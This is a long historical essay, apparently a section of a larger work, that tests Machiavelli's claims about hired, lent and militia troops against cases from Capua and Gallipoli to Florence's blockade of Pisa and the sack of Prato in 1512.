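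They did not make Venice safe, as its trouble with Carmagnola shows. Florence was also aware of the problem. Lang (2006), in *Der „zivile“ Krieg*, argues that Florence and its captains depended on each other in the fifteenth century, and that the city tried to draw them into its own networks of loyalty.

Caferro objects to calling Florence backward just because its contracts were short. Florence gave nearly everyone short terms. Its chief magistrates served for two months and the official who kept order in the city for six. Short contracts let the government review its soldiers regularly, keep the good ones and drop the rest. This is a fair defence of the fourteenth-century army that Caferro studied. Mallett concentrated on the fifteenth century, especially 1420 to 1450, when captains led much bigger forces. Both may be right, since frequent review probably works better on a man with twenty-five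 horsemen than on a man with several thousand.

### Why rulers hired them anyway

Mercenaries had a bad reputation long before Machiavelli. The Greek historian Polybius warned against them around 150 BC, yet Italian rulers relied on them for two centuries. Leeson and Piano argue that the rulers knew the risks and accepted them because they feared their own citizens more. In their model, insecure rulers hire more foreigners than secure ones do.

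Venice and Florence were similar in wealth, size and government around 1200, but then diverged. Most Venetians had a stake in overseas trade, and the city stayed out of the feud between supporters of the pope and of the Holy Roman Emperor that split other Italian cities. When Venice fought Verona in the 1320s, it raised 3,300 soldiers, all citizens. Florence had four violent or forced changes of regime between 1250 and 1267. In 1280 it banned its people from owning swords, and by 1341 it was hiring nearly all its cavalry.

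Venice made notable use of mercenaries four times between 1299 and 1369, and Leeson and Piano connect each of these exceptions with political trouble. The case from 1311 fits well, since disgruntled citizens had tried to kill the doge the year before. The cases from 1362 and 1369 are less convincing, because Venice hired those troops to put down revolts in Crete and Trieste, and even a government that feels safe at home can have good reasons to send outsiders against distant rebels.

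Their most interesting evidence is about which soldiers Florence hired. Nobles traditionally served as cavalry, while artisans and merchants served on foot. In 1260 a popular government that distrusted the nobles hired only cavalry. In 1302 a faction with more friends among the nobles hired only infantry. Each regime seems to have hired outsiders to do the job its opponents would otherwise have done. But the evidence covers only one campaign for each regime, and the second is less certain because Caferro reports that the army of 1302 probably also contained mercenaries supplied by allies, who do not appear on the Florentine payroll.

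Florence's use of mercenaries also has a military explanation. In 1260 a mostly native Florentine army lost badly at Montaperti to Siena and its allies, who had German mercenary cavalry. Caferro writes that Florence began to recruit mercenaries systematically after that defeat. In 1325 it lost again to an enemy with German horsemen, and it then started hiring Germans itself. Leeson and Piano reply that a need for specialists can't explain two centuries of hiring, because twenty years would have been enough to train citizens. That is reasonable over the long run, but a city that expects another attack next spring has to hire people who can already fight. Fear of the citizens may then explain why Florence never trained them.

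None of this clears the captains. Leeson and Piano assume that mercenaries plundered and deserted, and argue only that rulers were sensible to put up with it.

### Did mercenaries lose Italy?

Machiavelli's largest claim was that reliance on hired troops let foreign armies overrun Italy after 1494. Mallett blamed the divisions between the Italian states rather than their mercenaries, and most of the evidence supports him.

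The invaders used mercenaries too. Hired Swiss infantry made up about a third of Charles VIII's army, and Spain, the eventual winner, relied on Italian captains. One of them was Fabrizio Colonna, the nobleman Machiavelli chose to voice his condemnation of the profession in *The Art of War*. *Machiavelli's Art of War* points out that Colonna was a *condottiere* himself, and Mallett gave him more credit than any other captain for Spain's success in Italy. Captains from the system that had supposedly ruined Italy did well when a strong foreign crown employed them.

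The Italian states also did better when they worked together. A league drove Charles out in 1495, but in 1508 the pope joined the attack on Venice. Although Venice had one of the best-run armies in Italy, no contract with a captain could have protected it from that attack.

Mallett may have defended the Italian system too strongly. In his De Re Militari review of *Mercenaries and their Masters*, the military historian Clifford Rogers finds Mallett's case generally well made but objects to his remark that all armies of the time were mercenary in the widest sense. Rogers sees real differences between the standing companies of the French crown and the companies of even the steadiest *condottieri*. French soldiers were also paid, but they belonged to the king's army, not to a contractor who could take them elsewhere.

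Machiavelli could also reply that hired captains and divided states were parts of the same problem. A captain could bargain, delay or change sides because another Italian state was always ready to hire him, and states that could rent an army at short notice had less need to make peace with their neighbours. This is partly right, but it makes the mercenaries as much a result of Italy's divisions as a cause of its defeat. Replacing them would not have removed the divisions. Florence had its own militia in 1512, but it had no effective allies against a Spanish army and lost.

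## Why did he think lent troops more dangerous than hired ones, and was he right?

Machiavelli thought lent troops more dangerous than hired ones because they arrive as a working army under another ruler's command, so they can turn on the host as soon as they have won. He had some dreadful examples, but the record doesn't support his belief that betrayal was close to certain. In 1502 a French army recovered a city for Florence and the king gave it back. Machiavelli knew this case well but left it out of *The Prince*.

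### Why the ruin is "ready made"

In chapter XIII of *The Prince*, Machiavelli argues that a hired captain needs time and a good opportunity to seize his employer's state. The captain's men come from different places, and the employer found them and pays them, so the captain, a third party whom the employer put in charge, must first win enough authority over them. With auxiliaries "the ruin is ready made", because they already act together and already obey somebody else.

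This description doesn't fit some hired troops. Early in the fourteenth century the Byzantine emperor Andronikos II hired the Catalan Grand Company, which came as a complete army with its own leaders and ended up at war with him. Kyriakidis (2023), in *The Mercenary Identity in Byzantium*, cites the historian Angeliki Laiou's view that relying on such ready-made companies was disastrous. So Machiavelli's argument applies to troops organised under leaders the host didn't choose, which nearly always includes lent troops and may include a large hired company.

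Machiavelli writes that "in mercenaries dastardy is most dangerous; in auxiliaries, valour." Hired men who run away lose the war, but lent men who fight well win it and leave their host with a victorious foreign army in his country and nothing to stop it with. Machiavelli says this makes the host their captive, and that he is undone if they lose.

Some invented numbers show what this ranking depends on. A ruler keeps his state if his troops win and then don't turn on him, so his chance of keeping it is

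q × (1 − b)

where q is the chance that the troops win and b is the chance that they turn on him afterwards. Suppose hired troops win half the time and betray a victorious employer one time in ten. The ruler's chance is 45 per cent. Lent troops who win 80 per cent of the time but betray him half the time give him only 40 per cent, so he is worse off with the better soldiers. If they betray him only 30 per cent of the time, his chance rises to 56 per cent and he should borrow them. The two choices are equal when b for the lent troops is about 44 per cent.

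Valour hurts the ruler in this sum only if it raises b. It may well, since soldiers who can beat his enemies can probably beat him. But how much it raises b depends on his other forces, and a ruler with a decent army of his own has less to fear from brave lent troops.

Machiavelli had something like a figure in mind for b. In *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*, the chapter of the *Discourses* on this subject, he says that "for one who has succeeded with such assistance, hundreds have been betrayed". Taken literally, that puts b above 99 per cent, so even troops who never lost a battle would leave the host with almost no chance. It would then make sense to accept nearly any terms from the enemy, however hard, as he recommends. His advice applies only to states that have to rest all their hopes of safety on auxiliaries, a condition that *The Prince* leaves out.

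### Capua and Rhegium

In the same chapter, Machiavelli says that auxiliaries sometimes plunder their host at the urging of the ruler who sent them, and sometimes out of their own ambition. In both of his ancient examples, the soldiers acted for themselves.

Capua was a rich city in southern Italy that had turned to Rome for help against the Samnites, a people from the nearby hills. The Romans beat the Samnites twice, then withdrew their army except for two legions, which stayed to defend Capua in case the Samnites returned. The soldiers had little to do and began to enjoy themselves. They decided that the Capuans didn't deserve good things they couldn't defend, and they planned to take the city by force. This was against Rome's wishes too, because Rome had a treaty with Capua and intended to keep it.

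The Romans discovered the plot in time. In a later chapter of the *Discourses*, on conspiracies, Machiavelli says that the consul Rutilus announced the legions would stay on in Capua, which made the plotters think they could wait. When he began to separate them, they realised what he was doing and rebelled openly. Livy, who places these events in the 340s BC, says the rebels marched towards Rome and made peace without a battle. He also admits that earlier historians agreed on little except that there had been a mutiny and that it had ended. This makes the episode weak evidence for a general rule, though the motive he gives the soldiers is believable.

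Rhegium, at the toe of Italy, was less lucky. Around 280 BC Rome sent a legion to protect it during the war with Pyrrhus, a Greek king who had invaded Italy, but the legion killed or expelled the citizens and kept the city for itself. The citizens did not get it back for about ten years. According to Polybius, the Romans besieged Rhegium, took more than three hundred of the soldiers to Rome and beheaded them, and returned the city to its people, hoping to restore their allies' trust.

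Rome meant well both times, so judging its intentions correctly would not have protected either city. Their safety depended on whether Rome knew what its soldiers were doing and could stop them quickly. A host who borrows troops therefore has to worry about both what the sender wants and how well it controls its own men, and he cannot infer that control from the sender's good intentions.

The sender's authority over lent troops makes them dangerous if the sender is hostile, but Machiavelli overlooks that a friendly sender's authority may be the host's best protection against them. In his own example, Rutilus could break up the legions at Capua because they were Rome's and he was their consul. Nobody had such authority over Francesco Sforza when he turned on Milan, because a hired captain has no superior to whom his employer can complain.

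### Kantakouzenos and the Ottomans

The example in *The Prince* with the largest consequences is that of an emperor of Constantinople who brought ten thousand Turks into Greece to oppose his neighbours. When the war ended, the Turks refused to leave, and Machiavelli writes that this began Greece's subjection to them.

The emperor was John VI Kantakouzenos, and his main enemies were other Byzantines. When Andronikos III died in 1341, his heir, John V, was nine years old. Kantakouzenos fought the boy's regents for control of the empire, and each side looked for Turkish help. Kantakouzenos's first important ally was an old friend, Umur, who ruled the emirate of Aydin on the western coast of Anatolia. Umur's men helped him conquer much of Thrace, the region west of Constantinople, and pillaged it as they advanced. Kantakouzenos lost most of this help without being betrayed, because a western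 crusade occupied Smyrna, in Umur's own territory, in 1344, and Umur could no longer spare many soldiers.

Kantakouzenos turned to Orhan, the ruler of the Ottomans. According to *Destruction of the Greek Empire*, an older history, he promised Orhan his daughter Theodora in marriage and at once received five thousand soldiers. More came after the wedding two years later. John V's side fought them with Turkish auxiliaries of its own. Anatolian Turks had fought in Byzantine civil conflicts before. Novo Scriptorium's *Turkic immigrants in the Eastern Roman State* (2019) dates the earliest case in the sources to 1322, when Andronikos II sent them against his grandson.

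Kantakouzenos entered Constantinople in February 1347 and became senior emperor. In 1352 John V, now grown up, attacked Kantakouzenos's son Matthew at Adrianople, with Serbian, Bulgarian and Venetian allies. EBSCO's reference article on the wars says Kantakouzenos sent for ten thousand Ottoman auxiliaries, the same number Machiavelli gives. The auxiliaries won a battle against John's allies late that year. Around this time Turks also took Tzympe, a small fort near Gallipoli on the European side of the Dardanelles. According to Vasiliev's *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, Kantakouzenos tried to pay them to leave, and failed.

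In March 1354 an earthquake wrecked towns along the southern coast of Thrace. The Ottomans moved into Gallipoli and fortified it as their first permanent fortress in Europe. That November John V got into Constantinople, and Kantakouzenos gave up the throne and entered a monastery. The Ottomans took the city in 1453.

Machiavelli therefore has the central facts right. A ruler invited a foreign army, it won for him, and it stayed. His mistake about the "neighbours" matters because he wanted rulers to arm their own subjects instead. Novo Scriptorium notes that the Byzantines used Turkish troops mostly against one another in these decades, and only occasionally against the Bulgarians or Serbs. An emperor at war with half his subjects can't easily arm the population, and Kantakouzenos may not have had a large enough army of his own.

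It is also hard to say whether this betrayal came from the ruler's orders or his soldiers' ambitions. That distinction was clear at Capua, but it means much less here because the Ottoman commander in both 1352 and 1354, Süleyman Pasha, was Orhan's son and expected to inherit whatever he took. Orhan had sent the troops, and he kept Gallipoli regardless of who first thought of occupying it.

Kyriakidis quotes a definition of mercenaries from the history Kantakouzenos wrote after his abdication: soldiers who serve for pay, are always ready to campaign, and may not farm or trade. The definition leaves out whom they obey, which Kyriakidis does consider. He explains that a tenth-century emperor who wanted soldiers from Armenia or Bulgaria needed their rulers' permission and active help, so most such troops were allies, not mercenaries. Byzantine writers also thought that a foreigner who entered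 the emperor's service became his subject, and long service could make that partly true, but Orhan's men already had a ruler.

Kantakouzenos's invitation gave the Ottomans an easier way into Europe, and perhaps an earlier one, but without it they might have found another, and Byzantium might have been no safer. Turkish raids had already weakened Thrace. Vasilief does not clear Kantakouzenos of blame, but he quotes an earlier historian, T. Florinsky, who pointed out that the Serbs, Venetians and Genoese were all seeking alliances with the Turks then. If Kantakouzenos had refused Orhan's soldiers, his rivals might have taken them.

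### The French army outside Pisa

Machiavelli saw a lent army fail in 1500, when he was secretary to the Florentine commissioners travelling with Louis XII's troops. The king's Gascons deserted and his Swiss mutinied. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that Florence, having no arms of its own, brought ten thousand Frenchmen to take Pisa and ran more danger than at any other time in its troubles. Pasquale Villari's nineteenth-century biography, *Niccolò Machiavelli e i suoi tempi, vol. I*, reconstructs the expedition largely from letters in Machiavelli's own hand.

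The agreement was for 500 lances of cavalry, 4,000 Swiss and 2,000 Gascons. The king paid for the cavalry. Florence paid for the Swiss, the Gascons, the artillery and the transport, at 24,000 ducats a month, and hoped to need them for only two or three months. The king's chief minister, the cardinal of Rouen, wanted someone else to maintain the royal army. He made Florence start paying in May, well before the troops reached Tuscany, and promise another payment for the journey home. At the muster in Piacenza there were 1,200 more men than the agreement allowed, and Florence had to pay them too, at least once.

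Louis had meant to send Yves d'Alègre, but at Florence's request he gave the command to Beaumont, the only French captain in Tuscany who had kept his word to the Florentines, having handed over the port of Livorno when the terms required it. Under him, the army still stopped at Bologna to extract money from its ruler, robbed a local lord of part of his lands, and took the town of Pietrasanta without returning it to Florence.

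The Pisans then offered to surrender to Beaumont if the French would hold the city for 25 or 30 days before giving it to Florence. Beaumont wanted to accept, but Luca degli Albizzi, the Florentine commissioner, refused because too much could change in a month.

The army reached the walls on 29 June, about 8,000 strong and complaining about its food. The next day its guns knocked down forty *braccia* of wall, roughly 23 metres. The Pisans had dug a ditch and built a rampart behind the gap, and the attackers fell back in disorder. Beaumont told Albizzi that he could no longer answer for the outcome and blamed Florence's supply arrangements. By 7 July the Gascons had left. The following day some Swiss came into Albizzi's room and threatened to take their pay in his blood, and the day after that about a hundred of them dragged him away on foot.

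Albizzi's captors wanted him to pay another company of about 500 Swiss, who had arrived from Rome and to whom, by Villari's account, Florence owed nothing. Albizzi argued with them while they held halberds to his face. He wrote to his government that it had abandoned him as a lost man, but he also gave it useful advice in the same letter. The Swiss let him go when he personally promised them 1,300 ducats. The army broke up, with the cavalry leaving last, and the Pisans came out and captured two Florentine positions. Louis rebuked his captains by letter and offered Florence more troops, which it declined.

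The five tests give an awkward result for this army.

| Test | The army outside Pisa |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The king paid the cavalry; Florence paid the infantry and for the guns |
| Who appointed the officers? | The king, who agreed to the general Florence asked for |
| Who could recall them? | The king, though the Gascons left without waiting for him |
| Did they act as one body? | No; the Gascons, Swiss and cavalry behaved differently and left separately |
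| Where did their future lie? | Outside Florence |

The *Discourses* defines auxiliaries as troops paid by whoever sends them, so most of these soldiers don't qualify. Villari calls the Swiss and Gascons mercenaries, and Military History Matters, in an article on Machiavelli as a military thinker, blames the failures at Pisa on "Swiss and other mercenaries". They failed in the way Machiavelli expected hired men to fail. They lacked the unity he attributed to auxiliaries, and their valour gave nobody outside Pisa reason to fear them.

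He was still right that lent troops posed a different danger from hired ones. Beaumont could bargain with the Pisans because he was the king's general, and his soldiers could keep Pietrasanta because Florence could not order them out. Florence paid most of the bill, chose the general and had a commissioner in the camp, but none of this gave it command. Any state that pays for a service its supplier controls could be in the same position. Payment gives the state grounds to complain if the service is bad, but it still needs some way to make the supplier obey.

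### Arezzo, two years later

In June 1502 Arezzo and other towns in south-eastern Tuscany rebelled against Florence, backed by Vitellozzo Vitelli, the brother of the captain Florence had beheaded. Florence again asked Louis for help. In a letter of 12 July, printed by Villari, Florence's war committee, the Ten, told its commissioner in the field that the king had taken on the city's defence and meant to restore what it had lost. He was sending 200 more lances and 4,000 Swiss, besides the cavalry already there or close by. Florence would again pay for much of the infantry.

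The letters show how little authority the Florentines had over this army. The French commander on the spot, called Ubalt in the letters, was negotiating with Vitellozzo on terms the Florentines disliked. On 24 July the Ten told their commissioner not to consent, but not to upset the French captains if they insisted. The Ten wanted the rebels to surrender the towns to the French unconditionally, even though that would leave Florence, in their words, at the king's discretion.

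Florence got Arezzo back anyway. By 23 September the Ten were writing to one of their own leading citizens, Piero Soderini, in the city. Machiavelli discusses the episode in the first book of the *Discourses*, in a chapter on how badly weak republics make decisions. The French general made his own agreement with the people of Arezzo, occupied the city, and told the Florentines that they were fools who didn't understand the world. If they wanted Arezzo, they should ask the king, who could give it to them more easily with French troops inside the walls than outside. Machiavelli agreed, and thought Florence should have let Beaumont into Pisa on the same basis in 1500 and would then have recovered that city too.

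This is hard to reconcile with the rule that lent troops betray their hosts hundreds of times for every success. The king was the same in both years, many of the troops were of the same kind, and Florence depended on them completely. Machiavelli's advice about Pisa amounts to letting auxiliaries occupy the city and trusting their ruler to hand it over. He also argued that Florence would lose little by trying, since it could not take Pisa by force and, if the king kept the city, would at least learn what he was like. That is sensible, but it treats borrowing troops as a gamble whose odds depend on the sender's interests, whereas in *The Prince* he treats it as almost certain to end badly.

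### Borgia's three armies

Cesare Borgia, a son of Pope Alexander VI, is Machiavelli's model of a ruler who learned to rely on his own troops. According to *The Prince*, Borgia invaded the Romagna with French soldiers and took Imola and Forlì. He came to distrust them and hired the Orsini and Vitelli families instead, since they seemed less dangerous. When they proved disloyal, he destroyed them and used his own men, and his reputation was never higher than when everyone saw that he had complete control of his forces.

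Machiavelli was at Borgia's court for the last part of this, from October 1502, and his dispatches show Borgia relying on lent troops against his hired ones when he was supposedly moving from hired troops to his own. The hired captains had conspired against Borgia, and he was waiting for French cavalry to save him. The captains made peace with him on 28 October. Villari thinks they did so partly because they had no money to go on fighting and partly because the French lances terrified them.

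Then the king recalled all 450 lances, and they left on 22 December. Nobody at court understood why, and Machiavelli wrote that it had turned everyone's brains upside down. He estimated that their departure, along with Borgia's weak hold on Urbino, had cost the duke half his forces and two-thirds of his reputation. Nine days later Borgia met the captains at Senigallia, pretended friendship, and had them seized. Two were dead by the next morning. Borgia still had foreign infantry with him. He had had about 1,500 Swiss and Gascons that month, and another thousand Swiss were on the way.

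Borgia's success at Senigallia supports Machiavelli's admiration for him as a deceiver more than it supports a theory of armies. In *The Prince*, Borgia's reputation rises as he gets rid of other people's soldiers, but in the dispatch it collapses when the French leave. It may have recovered after the murders, but even then he could not take Siena because France would not allow it. That fits poorly with Machiavelli's description of him as complete master of his own forces.

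The chapter on auxiliaries also leaves out the kind of harm caused by the recall of the lances. The cavalry went home on the orders of their own ruler, Louis, at a moment that suited him, just as Umur's soldiers had done in 1344. Louis had not told his cavalry to attack Borgia, and they had not rebelled against him. A host can suffer badly from such a recall even if the sender and the troops are both honest.

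### Julius II's good luck

Pope Julius II wanted to take Ferrara. When his mercenaries did badly, he arranged for Ferdinand of Aragon to send him soldiers, which *The Prince* treats as obviously reckless. The French defeated the Spanish and papal army at Ravenna in April 1512. By Machiavelli's rule, this defeat should have ruined the pope, but the Swiss attacked and drove the French out. Machiavelli puts the pope's escape down to good fortune. Julius did not fall into the power of his enemies, who had fled, or of the auxiliaries, since they had lost and he did not owe them his victory.

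Ravenna was a disaster for Julius, and the Swiss may have surprised everyone. But the Swiss had been his allies on and off since 1510, so one foreign army helped him recover from the defeat of another. Neither army took Rome from him. The Swiss set themselves up as protectors of a new duke of Milan, and a few months after the battle the Spanish went into Tuscany and helped restore the Medici, which the pope wanted. Julius had called for both armies, but Milan and Florence had more reason to regret them.

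Ferdinand also had his own reasons to fight, having joined a league with the pope and Venice against France in 1511, and he wanted the French out of Italy as much as Julius did. Troops whose ruler shares the host's enemy are still auxiliaries by Machiavelli's definition, but their ruler has a reason to keep them loyal while that enemy remains. Julius therefore ran his greatest risk after the French left.

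Machiavelli explains this case away as he explained away Florence's survival under captains like John Hawkwood, by calling it luck.

### What a fair test would need

Machiavelli picked his cases because they went wrong or nearly did. Armies that arrive, fight and leave don't give historians much to write about, and even when they do, a writer who is collecting warnings will pass over them. Gallipoli supplies an example of his own kind with the opposite result. In 1366 Count Amadeo VI of Savoy, a cousin of John V, came east with about 1,500 mercenaries. Weapons and Warfare reports that he took Gallipoli from the Ottomans and returned it to Byzantium. His men were hired troops to him, but from the emperor's side they were another ruler's army, and they gave up a fortress that they could have tried to keep. (It was a private crusade more than a loan, so it isn't a perfect case. The Byzantines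 lost the place again about ten years later, when an emperor's son gave it to the Ottomans in return for help in another family war.)

A better test would be to list every occasion in a given region and period when one ruler asked another for soldiers and got them, and only then look up what happened. Collecting famous betrayals can't show how common betrayal was. The list would also need a rule about allies such as Ferdinand. Counting every allied contingent as lent would probably add many armies that went home, and leaving them all out would make lent troops look worse than they were.

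The comparison with hired troops is harder still. Rulers often borrow soldiers when they are already desperate, as Kantakouzenos was in 1352, and a desperate ruler may lose his state whichever soldiers he uses. A historian would have to compare rulers who borrowed troops with rulers in similar trouble who hired them, and record how many men each had of his own. If lent troops seized territory mostly from hosts who had almost no other forces, the evidence would support the narrower rule in the *Discourses*, about states that rest all their hopes on auxiliaries, but not the general ranking in *The Prince*.

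The results would need more than two categories as well. Rhegium lost everything, Capua narrowly escaped, the French outside Pisa left without taking the city, and Borgia's lances withdrew on their king's orders. Calling all of these betrayal would make Machiavelli's ratio look less absurd, but it would hide that only some of them support his argument about valour. Hired troops would need the same treatment, since Sforza's seizure of Milan is comparable to what happened at Rhegium.

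Nobody seems to have made such a count, so there is no good estimate of b for either kind of troops. Machiavelli's point about time holds up better than his ranking because it doesn't depend on how often betrayal happens. A host with a loyal garrison and some warning can act against a captain who is slowly winning over his men. But the host has to prepare for an army that already obeys someone else before he lets it in.

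## How did Florence's own militia perform?

Florence's militia obeyed the government that raised it and helped starve Pisa into surrender in 1509. Three years later it broke almost at once against Spanish infantry at Prato, and the republic fell within days. Machiavelli thought the defeat called for a better militia rather than a return to hired troops. His view was reasonable, but some of the precautions that made the militia safe for the government to keep probably also made it worse at fighting.

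### Recruiting and the law of 1506

The militia project followed another failure outside Pisa. In September 1505 Florence's guns breached Pisa's wall, but its hired infantry refused to go through the gap. *Pareceres sobre o ordenamento militar (Giribizi d'ordinanza), de Maquiavel* (Falcão, 2016) links this failure to the government's decision to let Machiavelli organise Florence's own troops. He began that winter in the Mugello and the Casentino, hill country to the north and east of Florence.

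Florentines first saw the militia in February 1506, when 400 men from the countryside paraded in the main square. Luca Landucci, an apothecary who kept a diary, described their white jackets, iron breastplates, pikes and handguns. He understood that they would live at home and come when the city needed them, and he thought nobody had ever arranged anything finer for Florence.

Machiavelli argued for the scheme in a memorandum, *La cagione dell'ordinanza*. He told the government that every state depends on justice and arms, and that Florence had little justice and no arms. The Great Council, a large citizen assembly that voted on laws, approved the militia at the end of the year, on 6 December according to *Niccolo Machiavelli*, an older encyclopedia biography. The government then divided the countryside into departments that each had to supply infantry. A new magistracy, the Nine of the Ordinance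 and Militia, ran the force, with Machiavelli as its secretary.

The law set a minimum of 10,000 men. About seven in ten carried pikes, as the Swiss did, one in ten carried a handgun, and the rest had crossbows and various blades. Constables drilled them on feast days, when nobody was working in the fields, and held larger musters about twice a year. The republic paid the men as soldiers only when it called them out. This made the militia much cheaper than a standing army, but even a keen recruit can't have trained for more than a few weeks a year.

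### Subjects with pikes

The militia's soldiers were subjects of Florence, not citizens, although writers often call it a citizen militia. Citizens were the minority of townsmen who could sit in the Great Council and hold office. People in the countryside were subjects, who paid taxes but had no vote. In Liberty Matters' *Liberty Not Taxation Was Behind Opposition to the Standing Army*, the historian David Wootton writes that the militiamen were conscript peasants and that in Florentine politics a man was either a citizen or a subject.

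Wootton blames one translation for much of the confusion. In 1965 Allan Gilbert translated *ordinanza* as "citizen army" in the first book of *The Art of War*, and Quentin Skinner, a leading historian of political thought, concluded that Machiavelli had devoted the whole book to defending citizen armies. Wootton also finds the mistake in a biography from 1954, before Gilbert's translation. Paul Rahe makes a similar case in *The Anatomy of an Error* (2022). He agrees that Machiavelli wanted to arm the population, but says that he never insisted on recruiting citizens or on making the recruits citizens. Specialists have continued to use the phrase "citizen army", including Marcia Colish in *Machiavelli's Art of War*.

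Wootton and Rahe are right about the militia of 1506, but Wootton slightly overstates the case when he says that Machiavelli never advocated a citizen militia in *The Prince*, the *Discourses* or *The Art of War*. In *The Art of War*, Fabrizio would take the infantry from the countryside but the cavalry from the city, and some of those horsemen would presumably have been citizens. He also says that Venice should have sent its own citizens to fight on land instead of hiring the marquis of Mantua. The army Machiavelli imagined was mostly peasants, but it had a place for citizens.

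The peasants only had to be Florence's subjects to count as its own arms. But they had no share in the government they were defending, which may be one reason they later fought badly. Wootton gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since he says the citizens of Florence showed no determination at all when they had to defend their own liberty.

When the Florentines expelled the Medici again in 1527 and restored the republic, they armed citizens in the city as well as peasants outside it. *La seconde république florentine (1527-1530) et l'émergence d'un héros nouveau* (Genzano, 2012) places the emergence of the Florentine citizen-soldier in these years. Andrea Guidi's *Machiavelli's Art of War and the fortune of the militia* compares the peasant militias of the two republics. The second republic withstood a siege for about ten months before surrendering in August 1530, far longer than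 the defenders of Prato had held out. But it also had better walls and thousands of hired soldiers, so we can't tell from the siege how much the citizens added.

### Guarding against a coup and a revolt

Florence's leading families had two reasons to fear arming anyone. Falcão reports that aristocrats suspected Piero Soderini, head of the government for life since 1502, of wanting a force under his own command so that he could make himself a tyrant, and that the argument lasted all year. The second reason was that armed subjects might rebel. Florence had already lost Pisa to a revolt in 1494 and Arezzo to another in 1502.

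Machiavelli designed the militia with both fears in mind. He recruited first outside the city and raised infantry before cavalry. At first he left out large subject towns such as Arezzo, which might have used the weapons to break away. The Nine looked after the men in peacetime, but the Ten commanded them in war, so no single committee always controlled them. Constables could not command men from their home districts and had to change companies every year. Falcão says the aim was to prevent military factions and make every unit obey only the central government.

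These rules were sensible, but they had a military drawback. Moving the constables every year gave them too little time to win their men over, as a hired captain needs to do. It also meant that a company might go into battle under a man it hardly knew.

The Florentines did not want one of themselves to command the militia, in case he became too powerful, according to the biography *Niccolo Machiavelli*. Soderini and Machiavelli chose Miguel de Corella, known in Florence as Don Michele, a Spaniard and former henchman of Cesare Borgia who had carried out the killings at Senigallia. The biography calls him "extremely ineligible". Senchenko (2024), in *The Emergence of the Idea of Manning the Armed Forces of the State*, finds some logic in the appointment. Corella was notorious for carrying out any order, however cruel, so he could not become popular with the soldiers or the public and use them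 to seize power.

Francesco Guicciardini, a historian from one of the leading families, reported that some Florentines suspected Soderini of hiring Corella to help him make himself prince. Modern scholars disagree about whether the suspicion was justified. Colish finds Roslyn Pesman Cooper's case against it persuasive. Florence dismissed Corella in 1507, and Soderini never attempted a coup.

Corella's appointment also conflicts with Machiavelli's later advice that a republic should send one of its own citizens to command. Senchenko explains that only mercenary leaders had the experience for the job, and Rahe says that Machiavelli hired a mercenary captain to oversee the training. Florence was therefore still hiring mercenaries for their military knowledge while raising a militia to replace them.

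The politics may also explain why discussions of the militia at the time hardly mentioned Rome, even though Roman legions appear throughout Machiavelli's books. In *Perché non si usa allegare i Romani* (2002), Mikael Hörnqvist argues that Machiavelli and his collaborators deliberately hid their Roman inspiration and introduced the militia step by step, because the political climate was extremely hostile to the Roman model. Florence's leading families had reason to dislike the comparison, since Rome's common people had used their military service to bargain for political power.

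Wootton allows that Machiavelli may have wanted to copy the Romans and thought it imprudent to admit it, but says the immediate model was Cesare Borgia. The choice of Corella fits Wootton's view well, but there is also some evidence for Hörnqvist's. In 1515, when the Medici were thinking about rebuilding the militia, Machiavelli wrote notes on how to do it, and Falcão observes that he now preferred to start with the city, which was closer to Roman practice. By then the Medici controlled Florence and Soderini was no longer a threat, so Machiavelli could have felt freer to say what he had wanted all along. But he had also learned from the first militia's problems, especially desertion, and may have changed his mind.

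### The blockade of Pisa

The militia's one success was the recovery of Pisa. In 1508 its men destroyed crops in the Pisan countryside. In the spring of 1509 the Florentines set up three camps, each of roughly a thousand infantry, to stop food reaching the city by road or river. Detmold notes that the government sent Machiavelli to the besieging army several times as a commissary. When the government suggested a quieter post at Cascina that April, he replied that he would have stayed in Florence if he had wanted to avoid danger and hard work. Pisa was starving by the end of May, and the Florentines entered it on 8 June.

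Rahe credits the militia with securing Pisa's surrender, which is too generous if he means that it did so alone. Florence had promised the kings of France and Spain money not to protect Pisa, and Lucca had agreed to stop helping the city. The Pisans had also been at war for more than fourteen years. The militia supplied men who could stay around the city for months at a price Florence could afford. This mattered because the army Louis XII lent Florence in 1500 had fallen apart within about two weeks of reaching the walls.

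Florence also had more control than it did with the French. Its own commissioners ran the camps, and when Pisa surrendered, no foreign general could keep the city or charge Florence for it.

Florence controlled its militia as a whole, but Falcão reports that a significant part of it often deserted. This counts against the argument that subjects make steadier soldiers because the state can find and punish them at home. The threat of punishment may still have reduced desertion, since nobody knows how many men would have left otherwise, but it was clearly not enough to stop it.

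A blockade suited part-time soldiers. They had to guard roads, burn fields and wait, and because hunger forced a surrender, they didn't need to storm the walls. Their success was little evidence of how they would behave against experienced infantry.

### The rout at Prato

In the summer of 1512 the Holy League, an alliance that included the pope and Spain, wanted to remove Soderini because he had sided with France. Ramón de Cardona, the Spanish viceroy of Naples, marched into Tuscany to restore the Medici. Stephen Bowd describes what followed in the University of Edinburgh's *The Machiavellian Massacre*. Soderini refused to resign or to pay the money the viceroy demanded, because he underestimated the enemy. On military advice, he kept the main part of his army in Florence and left a garrison in Prato, a walled town a few hours' march away.

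Accounts differ on the numbers. The garrison probably had between 2,000 and 4,000 men, mostly militia, under a hired captain, Luca Savelli. Cardona had somewhere between 5,000 and 8,000, with few guns and very little food. Many of his infantry had fought the French at Ravenna that April.

On 29 August the Spanish broke through part of the wall. Machiavelli described the result in a letter to a noblewoman, perhaps Isabella d'Este of Mantua. He wrote that the attackers forced the defenders back and that "after slight resistance, they all fled", and he accused the garrison of cowardice. This is strong evidence, because he had built the militia and had good reason to say that it had fought hard. But he also had a reason to criticize it. Bowd thinks Giuliano de' Medici may have helped to arrange the letter, in which Machiavelli calls the Medici his patrons, and he was unlikely to praise the troops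 who had tried to keep them out.

The Spanish then sacked the town. Estimates of the dead vary by more than a factor of two.

| Writer | Deaths at Prato |
|---|---|
| Guicciardini | More than 2,000 |
| Machiavelli | More than 4,000 |
| Bartolomeo Cerretani, a Florentine chronicler | More than 4,500 |

These figures don't measure how hard the militia fought, because most of the deaths seem to have happened after the fighting. Cerretani describes soldiers killing people who had thrown down their weapons and knelt, and killing about two hundred others who had locked themselves in the main church. Cardinal Giovanni de' Medici, soon to be Pope Leo X, wrote that the capture had displeased him but would be useful as an example and a terror to others.

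It worked. The Florentines forced Soderini out within days, the Medici returned, and in September they dismantled the militia.

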